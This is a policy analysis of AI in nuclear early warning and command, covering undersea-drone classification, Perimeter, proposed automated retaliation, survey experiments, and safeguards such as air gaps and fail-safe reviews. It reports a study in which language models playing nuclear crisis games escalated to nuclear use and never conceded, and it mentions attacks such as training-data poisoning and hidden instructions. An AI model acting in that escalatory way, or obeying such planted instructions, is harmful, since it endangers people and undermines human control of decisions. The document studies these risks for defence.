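Suppose a classifier reports a hostile underwater drone and the only evidence is a faint sound. The closest experimental comparison is the harder rounds of the aircraft test, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden and participants could not check the adviser's answer by looking at the picture. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their measure of automation bias, so their encouraging result for the cadets does not cover the condition most like an undersea contact.

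Bayes' rule shows why independent information matters. In the earlier invented example, an alarm from sensor A on an ordinary day meant a 9% chance of attack. Suppose an operator reviews each alarm and would confirm 95% of real attacks but only 10% of false alarms. The operator's confirmation multiplies the odds of attack by 9.5, which raises the chance to about 48%. If the operator rejects the alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

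Now suppose the operator sees only the classifier's score and has no way to tell real attacks from false alarms. An operator who trusts the classifier might confirm 95% of each. Because the two rates are the same, the confirmation doesn't change the odds. The chance of attack stays at 9%, although the commander now has two reports that seem to agree. More time would not help this operator unless it brought new information.

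A sonar operator could look for new information in several ways:

| Check | What it might reveal | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the original recording | The sound is very faint or matches no known weapon | A new weapon might also match nothing |
| Hold the ship on a steady course and listen again | The noise came from the ship's own manoeuvres | This does not apply to hydrophones fixed to the seabed |
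| Compare the contact with known vessel positions | A taxi boat or research ship was there | Many underwater vehicles do not broadcast their position |
| Trace every supporting report to its source | Several reports depend on one recording or classifier | The original alarm could still be correct |
| Send a ship or aircraft with active sonar | The object's position, movement and approximate size | This could take hours, and the object's owner might detect the sonar |

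In the Gulf of Tonkin, the crew of the *Maddox* mistook sonar noise for torpedoes. The noise came with each turn of the ship, so holding a steady course might have exposed the mistake. But a captain who believed that torpedoes were approaching would be very reluctant to stop swerving. To test a warning, an operator can therefore need the authority to do more than word a report, and may have to persuade someone else to accept a risk.

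An operator who listened to the recording could offer a second opinion on the classification, but not independent confirmation, because both would be using the same data. The operator might still recognise an animal or a boat engine that the classifier had no category for. Recognising such sounds would require regular practice with original recordings, which operators could lose if the software analysed most of them.

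None of the checks in the table would show whether an underwater drone carried a nuclear warhead, and several might not identify it at all. The operator could then honestly report only an unidentified object, perhaps with a list of the checks done so far. In a crisis, commanders would have to accept that answer while the search continued.

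## What would an automatic response do with an ambiguous warning?

Commanders who cannot identify a contact can keep searching, but automatic retaliation could remove that option. Under automatic retaliation, a nuclear response proceeds once set conditions are met, without a new decision by national leaders. The Soviet Union built a system that came close to this, and two American deterrence specialists have argued that the United States needs one based on AI. Both designs are mainly meant for missile attacks, so they would be poorly suited to a nuclear explosion in a harbour with no missiles and no obvious attacker.

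### Perimeter

The Soviet Union relied on a second strike, but a surprise attack on Moscow could have killed everyone with the authority to order one. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to guard against this. Its best-documented part is a set of command missiles that would transmit the launch order directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command.

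Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure around it:

1. Leaders who suspected an attack would send the preliminary command, which readied the forces to fire and gave a reserve command post conditional authority to act.
2. The reserve post would confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded.
3. It would establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.
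4. It could then issue the launch order.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, add that the system looked for explosions with radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. If the link to the leadership was dead, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" in an article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who had to make it work. Yarynich described a further check, in which the system would shut down if the link to the General Staff still worked and no more signs of attack came for between 15 minutes and an hour, because officials who could give orders were presumably still alive.

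Sources disagree about whether the people in the bunker had a real choice. Former Soviet officials contradicted each other in interviews for a 1995 Pentagon study, which became public with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). General Varfolomey Korobushin said sensors could trigger a launch of all the missiles even if every commander was dead. Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, said the military had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. The journalist David Hoffman wrote that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once leaders activated it, but he has also said three duty officers would have had to decide whether to launch.

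Podvig relies partly on Soviet documents, which deserve more weight than memories. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter, to be switched on in a dangerous period after warning the other side. The leadership did not support the idea, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though it is not known how much freedom the reserve post's crew had. Even with a crew, Perimeter fits the definition of automatic retaliation, because the officers in the bunker were not national leaders.

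Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely because leaders who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. The Soviet procedure also allowed leaders to hold back. One of Podvig's interviewees said that they might not have answered a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

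Russia appears to have kept the system. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites a retired Russian general, Viktor Yesin, who described it as improved and functioning. Outsiders do not know what would trigger it today.

### The case for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin point out that the time between a missile's launch and its impact is shrinking. Ballistic missiles already arrive within about half an hour, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes. If the president could not detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in that time, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by striking first. They argue that an automatic response would remove that hope and so make an attack less likely.

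In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) propose that each new president work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each in advance. In manual mode, the system would process warning data quickly and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that they had done so.

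The manual mode has advantages. Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so in an attack they would have to make the most important decision of their lives without having practised it. Working through the options in peacetime would help even if nobody built any software.

In the automatic mode Lowther and McGiffin describe, several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and the system would pass on a result only if they all agreed. Otherwise a human would step in. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. But the algorithms would share weaknesses if they had learned from the same simulated attacks, or if one faulty sensor supplied all of them.

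Requiring the algorithms to agree would also lose some of the speed that automation is meant to provide. Suppose that three algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks and make unrelated errors. All three would agree on only 86% of real attacks, so about one in seven would go to a human. That share would presumably be highest for unusual attacks, when the human would most need time.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the claim that time is running out. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track than ordinary long-range missiles but slower over long distances, so they would give leaders more warning. A cruise missile could arrive in six minutes only if it were launched from nearby, because at five times the speed of sound it would cover only about 550 kilometres in that time. O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but notes that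 this danger has existed for decades.

O'Brien also doubts that software could handle the data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where every piece is. In a crisis, an adversary would try to mislead sensors, and fighting might cut off their data. People would struggle with this too, but he doubts a computer would do better. He thinks AI should help analysts sort intelligence but never make the decision.

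The Soviet program VRYAN shows how a computer can strengthen its users' fears. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

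The United States does not seem to be rushing to build a "dead hand", a system for automatic nuclear retaliation. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that at the Pentagon, bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

### An explosion in a naval port

Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes in an American naval port during a confrontation with Russia. Satellites have detected no launch and radars have tracked no missile. The blast has cut cables and power lines, and six of the ten links between an automated command post and Washington are down. The president is alive but out of contact.

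The simplest form of automatic retaliation would follow one rule: if there has been a nuclear explosion and the leadership is silent, launch.

| Question | Evidence | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has a nuclear weapon exploded? | Shock wave and radiation | Yes |
| Are the leaders gone? | Six of ten links are dead | Yes if the threshold is half the links, no if it is all ten |
| Did missiles cause the explosion? | No launch or track | No effect, because the rule leaves this out |
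| Who was responsible? | Nothing yet | No effect, because officials chose the target in advance |

With a threshold of half the links, the system would launch at Russia because both conditions would be met. Both readings could be accurate, but the system would be wrong to treat them as proof that Russia had attacked and killed the president.

More sensors would not correct this. They could confirm the explosion beyond doubt, but the shock wave from a bomb in a Russian drone would look much the same as that from a similar bomb in another country's ship. Gathering evidence about who sent it could take weeks. The rule has a target only because its designers assumed they knew who would attack. That assumption was fairly safe for Soviet planners who imagined hundreds of American warheads destroying Moscow, but it is much weaker for one explosion in a harbour.

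In a hypothetical example, the silence adds only weak evidence that Russia was responsible. Suppose that, after such an explosion, officials think there is a 60% chance that Russia was responsible and a 40% chance that the cause was another state, a terrorist group or an accident. Suppose also that the chance of losing this many communications links is 90% if Russia was responsible, because it might also attack the network, and 60% if it was not, because the blast alone could do the same damage. By Bayes' rule, the silence raises the probability that Russia was responsible from 60% to 69%. Launching would still carry a 31% chance of attacking a country that had not caused the explosion.

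The longer the silence lasted, the stronger the evidence of an attack would be. If engineers took an average of 30 minutes to restore contact, and repair times followed an exponential distribution, the links would have a 61% chance of still being down after 15 minutes but only a 14% chance after an hour. Requiring an hour of silence would therefore make it much less likely that a broken cable would be taken as a sign that the president was dead, but the rule would be useless against the six-minute attack that Lowther and McGiffin fear.

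The system they propose would not necessarily launch. They expect it to confirm an attack with infrared satellites and radar, neither of which would detect an underwater drone. If it required confirmation from both, it would do nothing. If it also accepted an explosion as proof of attack, it would match the explosion to the closest scenario on the president's list, which might be a Russian submarine firing a missile at a naval base. A president could avoid this by choosing "wait and investigate" as the response to any unexplained explosion, but that response would not require an automatic system.

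Perimeter would probably have been more cautious than the simple rule. Leaders would first have had to send the preliminary command, and with four links to Washington still working, the system would probably not have met its condition that the leadership be lost. The danger would be greater if the explosion cut every link, or if someone else cut them deliberately.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a series of war games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which some teams could hack the other side's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of these teams did so, and that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of them launched a nuclear attack. Those figures alone do not show how much the ability to hack encouraged them, since teams without it might also have launched. But an automatic system that treated silence as evidence that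 the leadership was dead would make hacking dangerous in a new way, because a hacker who only meant to disrupt communications could satisfy one of the two conditions for nuclear war.

### Is there any reason to hurry?

A state attacked by an underwater drone would usually have no military need to respond quickly. O'Brien points out that Poseidon could hit ports, coastal cities and submarine bases, but not the missile submarines already at sea. It could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and he doubts that it could get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin list Poseidon among the weapons that could disable the American command system before it responded, but they do not explain how a drone that takes days to cross an ocean would do this.

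The Soviet Union also planned to wait. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because its strategic forces existed to retaliate and it had already allowed for heavy losses, the Soviet Union was not under pressure to launch its missiles before they were destroyed.

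Lowther and McGiffin consider relying on a stronger second strike. They object that the United States would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of its leadership, before responding. They also object that it would require a radical change of plan, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. The cost of that change is a serious objection, but the deaths are a weaker one, because an automatic launch does not stop warheads already in flight or save a port that has already exploded. It might save lives by deterring the attack, but submarines that can retaliate a week later would also deter it.

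This argument against hurrying is convincing for the United States, but not every nuclear state is so secure. Britain often has only one missile submarine at sea. If an explosion destroyed the base while the crew was out of contact, the government might fear it had lost its whole deterrent. Britain deals with this risk by keeping a handwritten letter of last resort in each submarine, which tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. O'Brien suggests the United States could do the same. A person still has to judge whether the government has been destroyed, and the submarine can stay hidden while that person finds out.

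States without a hidden submarine have more reason to fear losing their second strike, and Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that fear this most to be the most willing to accept risky automation. North Korea is an obvious candidate. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers the command system, though it does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry this out. An unexplained explosion in a North Korean port, even an accident with one of its own weapons, could look like the start of such an attack.

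A port explosion could also be the start of a larger attack, meant to disrupt communications before missiles arrived. Leaders might then want to respond quickly, but their satellites and radars would detect the missiles, so they could wait for that warning and still be able to respond.

The greater danger is that a system built to respond to fast missiles would also respond to a slow drone. No sensible government would automate its response to an attack that leaves it days to think. But it might automate its response to missiles and switch the system on in a crisis, and an explosion in a harbour could then meet the conditions for that response.

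### Would an automated threat work?

A government might also automate its response to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window shows that they won't swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect.

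Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning from Vladimir Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Putin kept control of the decision in one form of the threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a missile launch or strike aircraft.

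The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For the second, the researchers removed a sentence telling participants that a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the difference. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who each saw both forms of the threat.

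| Effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control | Public, first study | Public, second study | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to cross Putin's red line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

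The results for members of parliament are the most relevant to government decisions and also the oddest. The members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was in charge, members were less sure of their estimate or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The shift was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and only just statistically significant. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it.

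The scenario also favored automation, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would struggle to prove this, since it would not show its source code to an enemy and would be tempted to bluff. They reply that even a reasonable chance that the system exists might make the target more cautious.

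Vague references to such a system can already affect military decisions. In August 2025, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to a post in which former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand.

The experiments measured how people react to an automated threat, not whether the system would work. In the scenario, missiles or aircraft would trigger a launch, and sensors can detect both. If the trigger were an underwater drone, the threat might frighten people just as much, but the system would be far more likely to launch by mistake. Even a country that wanted to comply could not be sure of doing so, because one of its survey drones might set off a launch.

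### Nuclear crises played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, would behave in a nuclear crisis. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player could see the other's choice until both had moved.

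At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models differed a good deal in how far they went. Each made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
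| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game to the other two models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. This resembles what people worry will happen as decision time shrinks, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the difference.

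The games also included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. In one, it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the simulation turned this into a full exchange. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

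Payne summarises two earlier studies, both from 2024, that also found aggressive play. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and easily swayed by how the scenario was worded. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and developers have also released newer ones since Payne's study.

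These results don't predict what a real warning or launch system would do. The models were playing leaders in a game they could win, and no real lives were at stake. Payne's instructions made one leader inclined to take risks, and the rules required a move every turn. The results changed a lot with a deadline, so they could also change with different instructions. A military system would probably have a much narrower task, such as classifying a signal or matching it to a list, and might not use a language model. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

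The studies are more useful as a warning about taking advice from chatbots. An officer who asked one for options in a crisis might get more aggressive suggestions than a human adviser would give, especially if the question mentioned a deadline. But Payne's games leave out the hardest part of the port scenario, which is identifying the attacker. The games had only two players, so when a nuclear weapon exploded, each always knew who had sent it.

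## Which design safeguards are proposed, and what would each prevent?

Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but an engineer cannot design a warning system from that promise alone. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that would turn the promise into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley, aims to produce a menu of specific options.

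Some safeguards in the table come from published proposals or existing military practice. Those marked "inference" follow from known failures, such as the simulated attack of 1979, though experts may also have proposed some of them.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Remaining weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by sensors with no shared data or software | Several sources repeat one mistake | Some attacks show up on only one sensor | US rule for missile sensors; inference for software |
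| Raw data beside the AI assessment | Operators see only a conclusion | A faint signal may tell a person little | US rule from 1980; inference for AI |
| Calibrated confidence and an "unknown" answer | Software forces a contact into a familiar category | There are no real attacks to calibrate on | Pentagon request for scores; inference for "unknown" |
| Records of where each input came from | Staff count one source several times | Records may be incomplete | Published proposals |
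| Advisory AI kept apart from launch channels | A software error reaches the weapons | Leaders may still believe a false report | Published proposals |
| Exercise data kept apart from live data | Staff mistake a simulation for an attack | Simulations can enter through training data | US practice after 1979; inference for training |
| Tests on rare and deceptive cases | Routine tests miss dangerous errors | Nobody can foresee every case | Published proposals |
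| A safe state after a failure | Staff read a fault as an attack | An attacker may have caused the fault | Inference |
| Fail-safe reviews | No single office sees the whole system | The system changes after the review | US practice |
| Separate undersea reports on detection, type and owner | Confidence about one spreads to the others | Leaders may guess the missing answers | Inference |
| No higher missile alert on an undersea signal alone | A sonar contact starts a nuclear alert | A sea attack could precede a missile attack | Inference |
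| Time for forensic evidence | A state retaliates against the wrong country | The evidence may stay inconclusive | Inference, with some published support |

### Sensors that share nothing

The American rule for missiles requires at least two independent types of sensor to agree before an alert goes out. Even if the rule stayed the same, AI could weaken it if one classifier interpreted several of the feeds that NORAD's Pathfinder software merges, because a single mistake could look like agreement. A stricter rule would keep the two confirmations separate, with no shared data, software or training examples, until a person compared them. For an undersea contact, a classifier might analyse sound from seabed hydrophones while an aircraft crew searched the same water with active sonar and judged the echoes themselves.

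Outsiders do not know whether any nuclear-armed state separates its software in this way. A navy that did so would have to pay for a second sensor, a second program and staff who understood both. It would also lose some of the accuracy gained from sensor fusion, since each system would have less data. It could limit that loss by using fused data to decide where to search and a separate sensor to check any detection.

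Operators also need to see the original data beside the AI's assessment. For sonar, that means the recording and a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's pitch changes over time. The software should preferably show these before its assessment, so that the assessment does not influence what the operator hears. New instructions after June 1980 similarly required SAC's officers to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor feeds.

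The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, gives this idea some support. Presenters were less worried about AI output that people could validate without time pressure. But checking original data takes time, and operators need regular practice to do it well. A person may also hear nothing useful in the very faint sounds that worry a navy most.

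### Confidence, "unknown" and a record of sources

The Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies to attach a confidence score to every alert, but a score helps only if the software can also return "unknown". The classifier in the earlier sonar example lacked that option, so it gave "hostile drone" 98% confidence whether the sound fitted that category well, with a raw score of 4, or badly, with a raw score of −6. Engineers could require a raw score of at least 0 before the software named any category, and the badly fitting sound would then be labelled "unknown".

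This rule would not have saved the research institute's survey drone, which scored 4. Neural networks sometimes give high scores to sounds unlike those they were trained on. Engineers can therefore also train several networks separately and treat disagreement as a sign that a sound is unfamiliar. However, if the networks were trained on the same recordings, they might all make the same mistake.

An "unknown" answer also creates work. Suppose a sonar network reports 2,000 contacts a week and the software labels 5% of them "unknown". Staff would have to investigate 100 sounds a week, and a navy short of analysts might be tempted to relax the rule. Treating these contacts as either hostile or harmless by default would be a mistake. They might include a Poseidon on its first patrol, since few navies have recordings of one.

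A record of where each input came from would help prevent fusion software from treating reports that share a source as independent. In the sonar example, a complete record would have shown that all three reports depended on one classifier, so the software could have counted them once instead of three times.

Shanahan wrote in 2025 that leaders should, at a minimum, require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He worries that material from reports written for other purposes can pass into nuclear planning without attribution. The Federation of American Scientists workshop led to a recommendation that modernised command systems distinguish human inputs from machine-derived ones. Labelling inputs this way might have prompted someone to check the report about the Chinese ship before aircraft took off.

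The main obstacle is secrecy, because an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it learned something. The record might then list the source only as "intelligence summary". CNN found that American agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, which suggests that disclosure is not yet routine.

### How far from the launch order should AI stay?

The most widely supported safeguard is to keep AI out of the decision to launch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends barring AI from launch authority and other highly sensitive components. Workshop participants also proposed air gaps, so that computers running AI would have no network connection to other systems.

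Physically separating nuclear systems from other networks would stop an AI agent from sending messages directly between them, even if it ignored its instructions. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task. But complete separation would be difficult, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional networks could connect to the wider nuclear enterprise. People would also have to carry information across each gap, which takes time and can introduce errors.

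Software can also move closer to the launch decision gradually. A navy might buy a program to predict which hydrophones will need repair. Later it might let the program ignore data from hydrophones that seem faulty, and then let it decide which contacts reach the duty officer. Each change would look small, but the maintenance tool would have become part of the warning system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a roundtable of more than 60 people, proposes "firebreaks" to prevent support tools from taking on riskier functions without a new review, new tests and new authorisation. These would slow adoption, including of tools that might reduce errors.

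A US defence law for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), Russia has no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. But the commander of its missile forces said in a 2024 interview that replacing a human in a nuclear decision was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later.

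Experts disagree more about AI in early warning. Participants in the 2025 workshop counted it among the lower-stakes uses, at least for rule-based software that combines data. A few months later, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the same organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, described AI in early warning as having significantly higher stakes than AI that models ageing warheads. The memo's concern is more persuasive for underwater drones, where the most likely error is misjudging a contact.

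Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thinks the most consequential risks in nuclear operations may come from AI changing what commanders believe, rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons. Permissive action links, devices that block a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code, prevent unauthorised use, but they cannot stop a president who has the codes and believes a false report.

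### Exercises and failures

After the false alarm of 1979, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate facility. AI makes that separation harder to maintain because developers need simulated attacks to train classifiers for events that have never happened, so simulated and real data have to be brought together at some point.

Engineers could give every simulated recording a permanent mark and build live systems to reject anything that carries it. They could also install a one-way link that copies live data to the test site but lets nothing return. New software would still have to move from the test site to the live system eventually, so engineers would need to check that its training data carried the right labels. Tests on a separate copy may also miss faults that occur only on the live system.

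Engineers often design machines to fail into a safe state. A railway signal that loses power, for example, should stop trains. A warning system has no equally simple option, because if it shuts down, an attack could be missed, and if it raises an alarm, it could start a war. The best option is probably for it to report the fault. The AI would stop issuing assessments, staff would fall back on older tools and direct sensor feeds, and nobody would raise the nuclear alert level because of the outage alone.

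In Bruce Blair's account, NORAD took almost the opposite approach and counted an unexplained outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. This made some sense because a state that treated every outage as a fault could lose valuable time. Backup sensors reduce that danger. So do forces that can survive a first strike, because a state that has them does not need to guess why a sensor has stopped reporting.

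A system can enter a safe state only if it, or someone watching it, detects the failure. AI that looks for unusual sensor readings, which Agahi also suggests, could help detect a broken hydrophone. It would be less useful if the sensors were working but the classifier had mislabelled a real sound, because the readings would look normal.

### Testing for an attack that has never happened

The Federation of American Scientists memo contains the most detailed proposal for testing. Two Pentagon policy offices would write a standard risk assessment with Strategic Command, the military research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. Strategic Command would then apply the assessment with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which already oversees military AI testing.

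The assessment would cover three kinds of failure:

- **False outputs.** Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data like those it would meet in service. Some of these data would be highly secret, so public test results would not be enough.
- **Poor human oversight.** Operators would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they deferred to it too much.
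- **Deliberate attacks.** Specialists would try known methods of misleading the system, such as corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads.

The author also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear weapons programmes between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The council's members know a great deal about warheads and military operations, but none specifically represents expertise in AI.

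This is one policy fellow's proposal, not a description of Pentagon practice. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging AI in nuclear command. A year later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. They noted that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at similar ones, so a general certificate of quality would mean little. They recommended testing each use separately and judging the people and software as a team, including how the team's performance drifts over time.

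For undersea warning, such tests could draw on past mistakes. A classifier might have to deal with herring, a taxi boat, a ship's own propeller noise and a type of survey drone missing from its training data. Testers could also add decoys and recordings that an opponent had altered.

Even a thorough testing programme would leave large gaps, because few real cases exist to test on. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. An opponent can also look for ways to deceive the system that the testers did not think of.

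Frequent updates make the problem worse. If developers replaced a classifier every month, each version would run live for only about 30 days. Thirty days without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the version raises one on fewer than about 1 day in 10. Sensor A in the earlier example raised one on only 1 day in 10,000 and still produced ten false alarms for every real attack.

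Testing cannot prove a system safe, however many tests it passes, but it is still worthwhile because one clear failure can justify rejecting the system. The results are more useful when testers compare the AI with something simpler. The Federation of American Scientists recommends first checking whether a change in doctrine, organisation or ordinary technology would bring similar benefits with less risk.

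Uncertainty about testing is also a reason to use AI first in tasks other than early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, but gives priority to minimising catastrophic risks and preserving human judgement. If a maintenance program wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, the navy replaces a good pump, which is less dangerous than a false alarm of an attack.

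### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause nuclear weapons to be used. Tests usually examine one program at a time, whereas a review this broad can find problems that arise between systems, such as a summary that omits a sonar operator's doubts.

The United States has conducted a fail-safe review at least twice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes a committee, led by the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s, that identified improvements the government later made. No similar review followed for three decades, until Congress required one that included the missile warning network and the danger of a false warning. The new committee finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for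 a Safer World*.

That review ended before the Pentagon announced its "AI-first" strategy and before the Defense Innovation Unit asked for software to merge warning data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued in September 2026 for new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but these assumptions may not hold for AI. Su and colleagues propose that reviewers examine technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

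A fail-safe review is one of the more practical proposals because a state can carry it out without negotiating with anyone. Since 2023, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have promoted the idea in workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But interest in a workshop is much weaker evidence than a completed review.

Reviewers need access to closely guarded secrets, and officials may not welcome outsiders who look for weaknesses. A review also covers a system only as it is at the time. If developers updated a program monthly, a review every 30 years would cover about one version in 360. Governments would need to hold reviews more often, or require a new one after any major change to AI in the warning system.

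### Extra rules for undersea contacts

These general safeguards would help with both missiles and drones. Contacts at sea also need their own rules, because the evidence about them is weaker and arrives more slowly.

**Staff should report detection, type and ownership separately.** Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a contact is an underwater vehicle, a 30% chance that it is a weapon if it is a vehicle, and a 50% chance that it is Russian if it is a weapon. The chance that it is a Russian weapon is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. A single report of a "Russian drone, 90% confidence" would overstate that chance almost sevenfold.

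The type report should also list any evidence of a nuclear warhead, though often there would be none. Sweden came close to this format in November 2014, when its armed forces confirmed the presence of a submarine of unknown nationality. The disadvantage is that leaders usually want one clear answer and may fill the gaps with their own suspicions.

**An undersea signal alone should not raise the alert level of nuclear missiles.** An underwater drone cannot reach missiles in inland silos, so readying them would not make them safer. It might also alarm the other side, much as an American alert in 1973 may have prompted a Soviet one. A navy could still search for the source of the signal, warn nearby ports and move surface ships out of harbour.

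If a missile attack followed, satellites and radars would detect it, and the undersea signal would no longer be the only evidence. The rule is harder for Britain to follow because all its nuclear missiles are on submarines. Sending a second submarine to sea would protect it from a suspected drone, but an adversary might see its departure as preparation for war. Britain might need an exception for moves that protect its submarines without preparing them to fire.

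**Governments should allow time for forensic evidence before they assign blame.** A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that a slow response to a nuclear crisis can help calm it, partly because it gives diplomats time to talk. The argument was a general one, and applying it to an undersea explosion is an inference. A government could decide in peacetime which laboratory results it would wait for, and ask at least two laboratories to analyse samples separately.

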